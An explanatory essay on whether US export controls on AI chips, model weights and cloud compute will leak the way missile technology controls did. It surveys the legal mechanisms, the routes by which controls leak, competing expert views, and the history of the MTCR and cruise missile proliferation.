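# Whether controls on AI chips, models and cloud access will leak through commercial parts as missile controls did

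## How export controls work and the ways round them

An export control requires a seller to get a licence from its government before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The difficult cases are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A gyroscope that helps an airliner hold its course, for example, can do the same for a missile. Since 1987 a group of supplier states has tried to slow the spread of missiles by controlling exports of missile systems and their parts, many of which are also sold commercially. Since 2022 the United States has controlled exports of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). It has also tried to control trained models and computing power rented over a network. The missile controls held back some countries but not others, and commercial parts were one way round them. Whether the AI controls will leak in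 the same way is disputed, and much of the dispute is about how such rules work.

### Lists, uses and what the seller knows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls on dual-use exports. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, distinguishes four kinds of control:

- controls on items that appear on a list;
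- controls on named buyers, whom BIS places on its Entity List;
- controls on forbidden uses, which can cover items that appear on no list;
- controls on services that Americans provide, even when no controlled item changes hands.

A control list is a published list of items that need an export licence, each defined by technical thresholds. For AI chips the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), essentially the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000. A published list lets sellers check whether a product needs a licence, but it also lets manufacturers design products that fall just below the threshold. According to CSIS, after the first AI controls of October 2022 the chip designer Nvidia continued to supply Chinese customers with slightly slower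 chips, which in BIS's view gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

A catch-all clause covers items that are on no list. It requires a licence when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item is meant for a forbidden use. For example, a company that makes ordinary corrosion-resistant pumps can ship them to a fertiliser plant without a licence. The eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, the US clause, requires a licence for the same pumps if the company knows that the buyer will fit them to a rocket with a range of 300 km or more in one of the countries that US rules single out over missiles. The company also needs a licence if it knows that the pumps are for a rocket in such a country but cannot find out the rocket's range. BIS can impose the requirement by notifying an exporter directly, but an exporter who knows about the forbidden use needs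 a licence even without that notice.

Whether a catch-all clause applies depends on what the exporter knew, or had reason to know, about the buyer and the use. This test is called the knowledge standard. BIS defines knowledge to include certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about, and it infers that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. Suppose a dealer gets an order for 2,000 AI processors from a month-old trading company with no data centre, finds this odd and decides not to ask where the processors are going. That dealer very probably has "knowledge" in the legal sense. A dealer whom the same buyer deceived with competent forgeries probably does not, and neither does the shop that sold one hobby engine over the counter. The standard is stricter than a layman might expect, but it covers only sellers who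 had some sign of trouble.

### Rules that follow goods abroad

The discussion so far has assumed a seller in the United States. Two further rules determine when American law covers goods that others make abroad.

The de minimis rule exempts foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled US parts. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, sets the share at 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for a short list of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. If a Japanese firm builds a $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American components, the rule lets it sell the machine to Vietnam. Selling the same machine to Iran would fall under US rules because 20% is over the lower limit. BIS allows no exempt share for some goods. For example, certain foreign chipmaking machines bound for China fall under US rules if they contain even one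 listed American integrated circuit, unless an exclusion applies.

The foreign direct product rule goes further, since it can cover a product with no American parts in it. It applies to goods that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or that are made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. The standard example is an AI processor that a Taiwanese factory makes on American-designed equipment. The Taiwanese company needs to follow US licensing rules when it ships the chip, and the version of the rule for advanced chips applies to destinations anywhere in the world. CSIS found that no allied country has a meaningful equivalent. It also concluded that, under the December 2024 version for chipmaking equipment, effectively every chip on earth counts as being of US origin because American machines are used to make it. The rule's strength depends on how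 much the world relies on American tools, which at present is considerable.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The missile controls rest on an agreement among supplier states, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), with no such common instrument behind them. According to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, talks began in 1983 among France, West Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada and Japan joined them, an interim agreement followed in 1985, and the seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987. It now has 35 members. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016. China promised to follow the guidelines and applied for membership in 2004, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, the members turned it down over concern that Chinese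 firms were still supplying missile programmes such as North Korea's.

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement and is not legally binding. It has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry distributes its working papers. Members change the common control list by consensus, but each government decides on its own export licences. No member can veto another's sale, and the regime has no penalty for improper sales. Most penalties come from an American statute, under which Washington typically bars an offending company or government from US contracts, aid and arms for two years.

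The common list has two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles, that can carry 500 kg over 300 km, along with their major subsystems and the factories that make them. Under the guidelines reprinted in the MTCR's annex handbook (2017), members have a strong presumption against exporting these items, and they do not export the factories at all. Category II covers smaller systems that can still fly 300 km, and many components, materials, propellants, instruments and software. Members judge these exports case by case and with more latitude, largely because most of the items have civilian uses.

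The founders based the two numbers on nuclear weapons, taking 500 kg as the least that a first-generation warhead would weigh and 300 km as the shortest distance worth a strategic strike. A missile can usually trade payload for range, so one advertised as carrying 300 kg over 400 km may be able to carry 500 kg over 300 km. The handbook therefore tells licensing officers to judge a missile's inherent capability rather than its advertised figures. In 1993 the members extended the regime to missiles meant for chemical and biological weapons, which can be much lighter than nuclear warheads. As the Arms Control Association points out, they then had to judge what a buyer intended as well as what a missile could do.

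How many parts a control catches depends on its wording. An entry for equipment "specially designed" for missiles catches only equipment with no other function, while an entry for equipment "usable in" missiles catches far more. The handbook gives the example of any memory circuit built to military specification, because it could work in a guidance system. The regime's controls on know-how leave out anything in the public domain, and its software controls leave out mass-market programs sold at retail. Its catch-all clause is also milder than the American one. Members undertake to require a licence for an unlisted item when the authorities have warned the exporter. An exporter who finds out for itself need only notify the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

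### What a missile needs and what an AI system needs

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aeroplane with a warhead. It flies on wings through the lower atmosphere, usually powered by a small jet engine, and steers throughout its flight. Its four main parts are the engine, the guidance system, the airframe and the payload, and the Wisconsin Project's *Long-Range Missiles Primer* divides long-range missiles in general the same way. Bolkcom (2002), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Christopher Bolkcom* that almost all cruise missile technologies have legitimate civil uses. For example, accelerometers, which measure changes in motion for the guidance system, also set off the airbags in cars. Satellite navigation signals accurate to better than ten metres are open to anyone. The composites that make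 surfboards light and strong could do the same for an airframe. Designers of the early American and Soviet cruise missiles took their jet engines from existing fighter aircraft.

A frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable of its day, needs a different set of components. It needs processors, in very large numbers for training, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside each one. Without HBM, a processor runs far below its full speed. The system also needs a network fast enough for thousands of processors to work on one problem, and a data centre with the electricity and cooling to keep them running. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable software and hardware.

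The two lists do not match item by item. A missile needs one engine and one guidance set, and whoever launches it must physically have it. An AI developer needs many thousands of the same few components, but can use them from another continent. The last item on the AI list is a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Missile drawings and specifications can be copied too, but whoever steals the drawings of an engine still has to build it.

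### The AI controls from October 2022 to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of high-end AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping with advanced chip production there, a kind of control it had previously used only for weapons of mass destruction. In October 2023 it widened the range of chips and equipment to cover the slightly slower chips that Nvidia had been selling. On 2 December 2024 it added 140 companies to the Entity List, brought high-bandwidth memory under control and extended the foreign direct product rule. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and which put certain model weights on the control list for the first time. A companion rule that month required chip factories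 to presume that advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips unless they could show otherwise. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. On 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally withdrew most of that rule, including the entry for model weights, and began requiring a licence for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

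### Five ways a control can leak

A control leaks when someone it is meant to exclude gets the capability by a route that the controlling government did not approve. Licensed sales are therefore not leaks, however unwise they may be. In 1998 France, a founding member of the MTCR, surprised many observers by reporting the sale of a long-range, accurate and possibly stealthy cruise missile, the Black Shahine, to the United Arab Emirates. The sale was not a leak, because the regime's guidelines leave such decisions to each government and the French government had approved it, though critics could fairly call it a failure of the regime's policy. Sales of chips to a Chinese company under a BIS licence are not leaks either. The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and tighter enforcement does not stop a sale that a government wanted to happen.

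Diversion is the movement of a controlled item from its declared buyer or country to a forbidden one. For example, a server has been diverted if a Malaysian company buys it for its own use and it ends up in Shenzhen. Somebody in the supply chain has usually lied, so investigators have a false statement to look for.

Substitution means building the forbidden item from parts that the control list does not cover. It may involve no lie, and no offence unless a seller along the way had knowledge in the legal sense. Bolkcom thought cruise missile technology "hides in plain sight" for this reason, with few telltale purchases to alert export monitors. An AI developer can similarly use more chips that are slower and fall below the control threshold, or use chips from a supplier that the controls do not reach.

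Buyers can get round export controls by purchasing an item lawfully and upgrading it afterwards. A country can import a cruise missile or drone that falls short of the MTCR's limits of 300 km range and 500 kg payload, and then use civilian technology to extend its range or convert it. Sweden did something similar before the MTCR existed, when it turned a French target drone into an anti-ship missile with a range of 250 km. MTCR members are supposed to get a promise from the buyer's government that nobody will modify the item without consent, at least where the export could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, but this safeguard depends on the buyer keeping its word. The AI equivalent would be a processor that is legal when sold and that the buyer later makes faster or fits with more memory.

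Remote access lets a customer in a forbidden country run its work over a network on chips that stay in a permitted country, in the possession of the company that declared them. This has no real parallel in the missile trade. BIS (2026) cited remote access to justify the November rule, which it presented as a way to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

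Controlled drawings, software and model weights can leak by being copied, while the original stays where it is. Weights can be stolen, or the developer can publish them. A rival without the weights can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. BIS's export controls exclude software and information that have already been published, but have no such exclusion for hardware. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download therefore puts them outside the rules.

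## The main views on whether AI controls will leak

Hardly anyone in this debate now denies that the AI controls leak. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had opened the session by naming smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as the ways around the rules (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). People disagree about why the controls leak, whether anyone can stop the leaks, and how much they matter. Some hold that controls on widely traded technology always leak and push rivals to make their own. Others think that AI chips are unusually easy to control and that Washington has controlled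 them badly. A third group expects determined buyers to get around the controls eventually and sees the delay as the benefit.

### Leaky controls and stronger rivals

James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CEPA, bases his argument on past American cases. When the United States tightened controls on machine tools in the 1980s, he writes, its own toolmakers went out of business and it came to depend on foreign suppliers. When it blocked satellite exports to China, European firms developed their own components, and manufacturers advertised satellites as free of American controls. When it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey built the Bayraktar, which is cheaper and, many observers think, better.

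The case closest to AI chips is the attempt in the 1990s to keep fast computers from China. The control list then set a threshold in MTOPS, a measure of theoretical operations per second and a forerunner of today's TPP. Lewis says the threshold failed because buyers combined chips that fell below it to get the performance they wanted, and because chips improved so fast that officials had to keep raising it to match what foreign firms were selling. He expects the present controls to end the same way, with a stronger Chinese chip industry.

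Lewis concedes that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products worse, and he counts the know-how behind military jet engines as a success. His list of failures is hard to judge because he doesn't estimate how these industries would have done without the controls. American machine-tool makers, for instance, faced strong Japanese competition anyway.

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, make a more careful version of the argument in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025). They draw on a single long case, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld technology from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. The Soviet Union still got much of what it wanted. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working on stealing foreign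 technology. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet economy did more to hold the country back than CoCom did. Managers with quotas to meet had little reason to try anything new. At one chemical plant, they made the British equipment suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say how many hands to use and which way to turn. Lind and Mastanduno think China does not have this handicap. Its firms smuggle, stockpile and rent technology, as the Soviets did or would have done, but then improve on what they get. They add that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which wears out both enforcers and allies. They also argue that a rival needs only technology that is good enough, since the Soviet military remained dangerous even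 though Soviet technology lagged for decades.

Nvidia's argument starts with the market. In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure", according to the German broadcaster DW. He said Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia would take the second-best option, and that the ban had given Chinese chip designers energy and government support. By October he was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to nothing (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He describes the race as being about "which stack the world runs on", meaning the chips and the software that developers write for them (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Nvidia*). If Chinese developers write for Huawei's chips, their models will run best on those chips wherever in the world people download them. *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026),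 a summary of his April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that he cites the collapse of American telecoms exports after Huawei's rise as a warning.

Huang also denies that selling chips to China would arm it. In The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*, he argues that the Chinese military does not need Nvidia's chips, because China has plenty of computing capacity and Washington could limit the supply at any time.

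Huang sells the chips, so he has an obvious interest, and two of his claims are hard to reconcile. In May 2026, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026), he said that China did not need American chips, but seven months later he conceded that smugglers were supplying them. Both statements can be true if Huawei covers the Chinese state's security needs, which is roughly how he went on to explain the first, while commercial developers still want Nvidia's products. In that case, though, the controls are making life harder for those developers, as intended. His written statement to the committee (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) was more guarded than his earlier remarks. He still wanted the world's AI to run on American technology, but added that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other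 country. He also wrote that no company alone can stop smuggling.

The London institute Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chips matter less than they did, because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and more efficient designs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model in spite of the controls. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power and wants to keep them. It also wants to add others, such as checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, because it expects someone to get round any single control.

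### Few suppliers and poor enforcement

Chris McGuire worked on chip policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he is defending rules he helped to shape. He made his case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), a podcast debate with his colleague Sebastian Mallaby. He starts with the machines that make chips. Five companies produce the vast majority of advanced equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. He says nobody can design American technology out of that supply chain, which keeps the foreign direct product rule strong.

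McGuire's second step is that China cannot make enough chips. He agrees with Huawei's founder that a data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But he estimated that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions about its factories. He put Huawei's best chip at about five times worse than Nvidia's, and inferred from Huawei's own plans that the gap would reach seventeen times within two years. Each generation of models also needs more computing power than the last, so he expected the shortage to hurt more every year. He thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the chips for a frontier training run of reasonable length, unless America supplied them.

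McGuire treats the leaks as faults of drafting and enforcement. At the time of the debate, DeepSeek could legally have trained its next model entirely on an American company's cloud. Mallaby suggested that this loophole was bigger than the enforced part of the rules, and by then McGuire agreed. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) adds that Chinese firms inside the United States can still buy AI chips without a licence, and that the government leaves too much of the policing to the sellers. McGuire welcomed the rule of November 2026, which limits rentals and requires a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. He expected Congress to pass three further measures by the end of the year.

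The weak point in this case is that no one has established how many chips have reached China or Chinese shell companies. McGuire himself says that finding this out was the most important task of the December hearings, and that Huang could not or would not say. Without that number, the claim that the leaks are small compared with the shortage rests on estimates of Chinese production and leaves out an unknown quantity of imports. Mallaby also pointed out that Chinese models were only three to six months behind American ones. McGuire replied that the gap would be even smaller if China had more chips, and that Chinese companies themselves complain of a shortage of computing power. Those complaints are decent evidence that the controls are having an effect, but they don't show how much the controls slow the models.

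Other writers hold the same view because chips are physical objects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, because officials can track and withhold chips, whereas algorithms and data are intangible. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation does not show how far distillation, which McGuire concedes is helping Chinese firms, could make up for a follower's shortage of computing power.

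*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that relies on advanced chipmaking being complex and concentrated among a few producers. The paper warns that innovation could sharply reduce the computing power needed for a given AI ability, and its treaty would ban research into ways of making chips that nobody can track.

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress partly agrees with both camps. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, he says that blanket bans must cover dozens of countries to stop smuggling, which drives customers to foreign suppliers. One exception in the January 2025 rules let a single firm in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, and a smuggler could set up a shell company in hours for a few thousand dollars. Burga would cut that limit to 200, but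 keep the higher limit for chips with built-in security features. CSIS also partly blames enforcement in its survey of allied law. Most allies have the legal power to impose some chip controls, so gaps in the coalition also come from a lack of capacity or will.

### A delay worth its cost

*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), a University of Maryland report, only partly supports the case for using controls to delay proliferation. It reviews American efforts to control dual-use technology during and after the Cold War and concludes that denying technology to determined proliferators "slowed but rarely stopped" them. It considers any such effort at best a stopgap, though one that may buy some time.

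They judge separately whether controls are worthwhile, and say so mainly of cooperative arrangements, in which countries trade a technology under agreed rules and open themselves to checks. They say that denying countries a technology also provoked domestic production and political opposition. They consider controls more feasible for hardware with few sources than for software, and think attempts to deny a technology that is almost all software will probably fail. Of the five technologies they assessed in detail, computer vision is the closest to AI models, and they found it desirable to control but not feasible. They thought the most powerful interested parties would rate controls on AI as a whole neither feasible nor desirable, but they did not examine AI as a whole in as much detail as the other five. They published in June 2023, eight months after the first chip controls.

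The more favourable assessments of CoCom support the claim that delay is worthwhile. Lind and Mastanduno, who are sceptics, report two of them fairly. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capability. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The figures differ even on the size of the lead in the 1970s, so none of them supports a strong conclusion.

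Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, go further and say that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked, though they spend most of their essay on its failures. They too give much of the credit to Soviet disorder, in which a truck plant, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all compete for the same IBM computer. China is trying to stop its provinces and firms from competing in this way. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom had nearly ideal conditions and still produced mixed results, so nobody should expect much from the chip controls. They recommend first finding out where the chips are.

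How much a delay is worth depends on what happens during it. Mallaby recalled the head of a leading AI company telling him, two or three years earlier, that leaks did not matter because the controls only had to slow China for three or four years, by which time AI would be improving itself and the race would be over. Mallaby no longer believes this, because law firms, factories and armies will take years to adopt AI. McGuire does not rely on this argument either. He thinks a longer lead is worth having at any stage, and that the controls were a good bet even for officials who doubted that AI would advance so fast.

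Mallaby also argued that by targeting China, Washington gave up the chance to recruit it as a partner in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answered that the Chinese government regards arms control as a trick that helped America defeat the Soviet Union, and would not have cooperated in good faith.

### Comparisons with the missile regime

Writers on AI often draw comparisons with uranium, CoCom or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They compare chip controls with the MTCR less often, and briefly. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the closest comparison. He calls the chip controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime and lists the MTCR in a note among analogous arrangements. He expects governments to keep strengthening the chip regime step by step, with the help of Japan, the Netherlands,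 Taiwan and South Korea, but does not ask whether it will leak as the missile regime did.

According to CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, experience with the MTCR shaped the Wassenaar Arrangement, the loose 42-country body that succeeded CoCom. Wassenaar lists the most advanced chipmaking machines but, as Lind and Mastanduno point out, does not require members to withhold them.

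In June 2026 the American government required a licence for foreign access to an AI model, and Telecomlive's *US just treated an AI model like a missile* (2026) classed the model with missile guidance systems. By 26 June, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the government had exempted trusted partners and the developer's own foreign staff. Foreign users regained access to the developer's more widely used model on 1 July, after two and a half weeks, which is too short a time to learn anything about leakage.

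The choice of comparison matters because each one rests on assumptions about the parts being controlled. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* describes how officials came to treat missiles like the nuclear weapons they might carry rather than like fighter aircraft, which states sell to their friends. But missile parts remained ordinary aerospace goods, with far more makers and buyers than enriched uranium has. Those who liken AI chips to uranium assume that chips will stay scarce and traceable, while Lewis, whose examples are machine tools and drones, assumes they will not.

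### What each position predicts

If Lewis, Lind and Mastanduno are right, better enforcement will speed up Chinese chip production and help Huawei win foreign customers from Nvidia, so even controls that never leaked would fail in the long run. McGuire's position instead implies that Chinese output should stay a small fraction of American output as long as the toolmakers keep restricting sales to China, and that closing a loophole should make Chinese models later or weaker. The November 2026 rule is a fair test. If the government enforces it for a year or two and Chinese models are still only a few months behind, that will be evidence against his account, although distillation could explain some of the result.

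Those who value delay expect buyers to find another route after each tightening and reach their goal some years late, with the delay shrinking as the buyers' own industry matures. This is the only one of the three views on which controls can leak heavily and still have been worth imposing. It is also the hardest to refute, because nobody can observe how soon the buyers would have reached their goal without the controls.

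### Six dividing questions

1. Can a developer build frontier computing power from hardware that the controls do not cover? Lewis says that buyers did much the same under the MTOPS limits. McGuire accepts that stacking weaker chips works but doubts that China can get enough of them.

2. How far can catch-all rules reach? Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the usual clauses as covering unlisted software and know-how meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. A Chinese company training a commercial model fits neither description, so much depends on whether American rules that go further work better.

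3. Does it matter where a chip is, if customers can use it from anywhere? McGuire once saw some merit in having Chinese developers on American clouds, because Washington could cut them off. Mallaby asked how anyone would do so without knowing which accounts were Chinese.

4. Can a government control something that people can copy? Brockmann notes that transfers of models are far less visible to officials than shipments of goods. Mallaby worries most about models that anyone can download, since nobody can take them back.

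5. Would better enforcement close the leaks or move them elsewhere? Lind and Mastanduno quote the analyst Gregory Allen, who says that Chinese buyers hunt for loopholes every day while the American government has managed about one update a year. McGuire and Burga think that better rules and trackable chips could change those odds.

6. How much leakage would defeat the purpose? Lind and Mastanduno would still count the controls a failure if China's AI were good enough for its military, even with America ahead, while McGuire would count any lengthening of the lead as a gain.

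## What missile controls stopped and what they let through

It is only partly true that missile controls leaked through commercial parts, as comparisons with AI controls usually assume. The controls helped to end several ballistic missile programmes, and most of the ballistic missiles that spread came from governments that sold them or taught others to build them. Commercial parts mattered more for cruise missiles and drones. They matter most in Russia's present production, but Russia had a large missile industry long before anyone tried to cut off its electronics.

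### Condor II

Argentina began work on the Condor II after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. Its air force wanted a ballistic missile that could carry 500 kg a distance of 1,000 km, enough to reach the islands from the mainland. According to NTI, Egypt and Iraq joined because they wanted a missile that could reach Israel. Iraq agreed to provide just over three quarters of the money, Egypt acted as go-between, and Argentina contributed the European suppliers it had found for an earlier, smaller missile. A Swiss group called Consen managed the project, and more than 150 West European engineers and twenty firms worked on it. A West German company handled guidance and integration, an Italian one supplied motors and a French one supplied control systems. These were specialist aerospace products, and few companies could have replaced the suppliers.

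The MTCR did not cut off those suppliers by itself. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) records that in the winter of 1987–88, months after the regime began, it emerged that many of them were still at work, including firms in member states. Sweden and Switzerland, whose firms also helped, were not yet members. American prosecutors did more immediate damage to the network. In 1988 they charged the Egyptian-born Abdelkader Helmy with conspiring to export missile materials, and he later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon fabric used in rocket nozzles. Egypt's president sacked his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989.

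Iraq stopped paying in the same year. NTI links this to falling oil prices and the end of Iraq's war with Iran. Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, in *Looking Back*, his assessment of the regime at twenty for Arms Control Today, thinks Baghdad left to build its own missiles. Argentina was left alone with an unfinished missile whose guidance did not work properly, while prices there rose by 40% a month. One scholar put the cost of continuing without partners at $6.6 billion or more. On a visit to Washington in September 1989, President Carlos Menem learned that Argentina would lose American credits unless it ended the programme. He had officially ended it by November 1990, according to a CIA report that FAS cites. Argentina then shipped components to Spain and on to the United States, and in 1993 it decided to tear down the plant. In return it got access to American computers, nuclear technology and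 aircraft guidance systems. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the missile never flew.

Bowen attributes the outcome largely to the members' embargo and American pressure. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits the possibility that the money ran out and Washington offered a good deal. The embargo probably mattered because it made every other problem more expensive to solve.

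Egypt still obtained missiles. While it was working on Condor II, it shipped at least two of its Soviet-made Scud missiles to North Korea, whose engineers took them apart and copied them. Wisconsin Project's *Egypt's Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea* reports that Egypt received documents, drawings and extensive access to North Korea's production line in exchange. None of this required a licence from an MTCR member.

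### Other abandoned programmes and the estimates of the regime's effect

*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) lists nine successes widely credited to diplomacy based on the regime's standards, starting with Condor II. In 1990 Taiwan dropped a satellite launcher that could also have been used as a missile. Brazil ended two missile programmes in the early 1990s, South Africa gave up a missile and a related space launcher in 1994, and Libya agreed in 2003 to eliminate its larger missiles.

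Missile controls relied on more than refusing licences. Bowen describes how the United States persuaded France not to sell rocket-engine technology to India and Brazil. It also persuaded Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their space launcher projects, using a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon on how unlikely such projects were to recover their costs. According to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, an assessment for the regime's 25th year, Brazil joined the regime in 1995 only after it had won American technical help for its own launcher.

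At least one entry on Spector's list is doubtful. He includes a Chinese decision in 1992 not to transfer M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp writes that China supplied M-11s to Pakistan in 1992–93.

Estimates of the overall effect vary widely. Bowen thought the regime had slowed missile proliferation "dramatically" in its first ten years by making programmes more expensive and politically harder to pursue. In a 2017 University of Pennsylvania paper, Knox compiled data on every ballistic missile that any state possessed in May of that year and also concluded that the regime had slowed their spread. Karp counted about a dozen countries actively considering missiles of intercontinental range in the late 1980s, and by 2012 he could name four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan.

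In Arms Control Today, Sidhu called the MTCR's achievements against weapons of mass destruction "minimal at best and dubious at worst". In 1996 a panel under the former CIA director Robert Gates accepted that the regime had been a good influence, but said that American intelligence had relied on it too heavily when forecasting that no new country would soon threaten the United States with missiles. In *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2021), Alberque and Wright concluded that the regime had bought time, and that a state willing to pay the costs would probably get its missiles anyway.

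Optimists and sceptics are partly measuring different things. Bowen and Karp look at how many countries tried to build long-range ballistic missiles and gave up. Sidhu looks at those that did not give up. Spector, an optimist, agrees that the regime's worst setbacks were the growing arsenals of Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and India, which were all outside it at the time. By 2018 North Korea had demonstrated a missile with a range of about 8,000 km.

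### Why cruise missiles were harder to hold back

The regime did much less about cruise missiles than about ballistic missiles, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* draws the same contrast. This is partly because a long-range ballistic missile needs large rocket motors, special propellants and materials that survive re-entry into the atmosphere. Few civilian products apart from space launchers use these things, so a supplier has good reason to ask what they are for. A cruise missile can use much the same engine, autopilot and airframe as a small aircraft. At the 1987 press conference announcing the MTCR, an American official said the regime left out piloted aircraft because that market, with tens of billions of dollars in annual trade, was much harder to control. The regime's rules covered cruise missiles, but many of their parts came from the aircraft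 industry.

Satellite navigation made the problem worse. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained in *Nonproliferation* (2004) that historically almost no countries except the superpowers had land-attack cruise missiles, because hitting a distant target on land took sophisticated guidance and a complicated support system. Anti-ship missiles were simpler and far more common. GAO warned that a country could use commercial satellite navigation receivers and lightweight engines to make its missiles more accurate, extend their range and convert some anti-ship missiles to hit targets on land.

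Members tried to update the control list, accepting six of eight American proposals on cruise missiles and drones between 1997 and 2002. In 2002 they agreed to control small, fuel-efficient gas turbines and integrated navigation systems. But Gormley pointed out in *Addressing the Spread of Cruise Missiles and Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAVs)* that several new companies were selling complete flight-control systems that could turn a piloted aircraft into one that flew itself, and that no export control covered them. The United States proposed a control on these systems at the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2003, but the proposal failed because other members thought it too vague about which technology it covered.

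Iraq showed in 2003 what a modest conversion could achieve. After the American invasion, weapons inspectors found that Iraq had modified ten Chinese anti-ship missiles to attack targets on land. Mahnken's *The Cruise Missile Challenge* (2005), written for a Washington defence think tank, reports that American and Kuwaiti missile defences shot down all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles aimed at military targets. They stopped none of the five cruise missiles that Iraq fired at Kuwait, one of which came close to the US Marines' headquarters. These weapons descended from a Soviet design that entered service in 1959, so they are better evidence of the value of old imports than of modern commercial electronics.

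### The 2004 forecasts

GAO reported that at least 70 countries had cruise missiles, mostly short-range anti-ship weapons, and that there were at least 75,000 worldwide. It also cited American intelligence forecasts for land-attack cruise missiles, the more worrying type. Six "countries of concern" would have them by 2005, up from three in 2000, and one to two dozen countries overall probably would by 2015.

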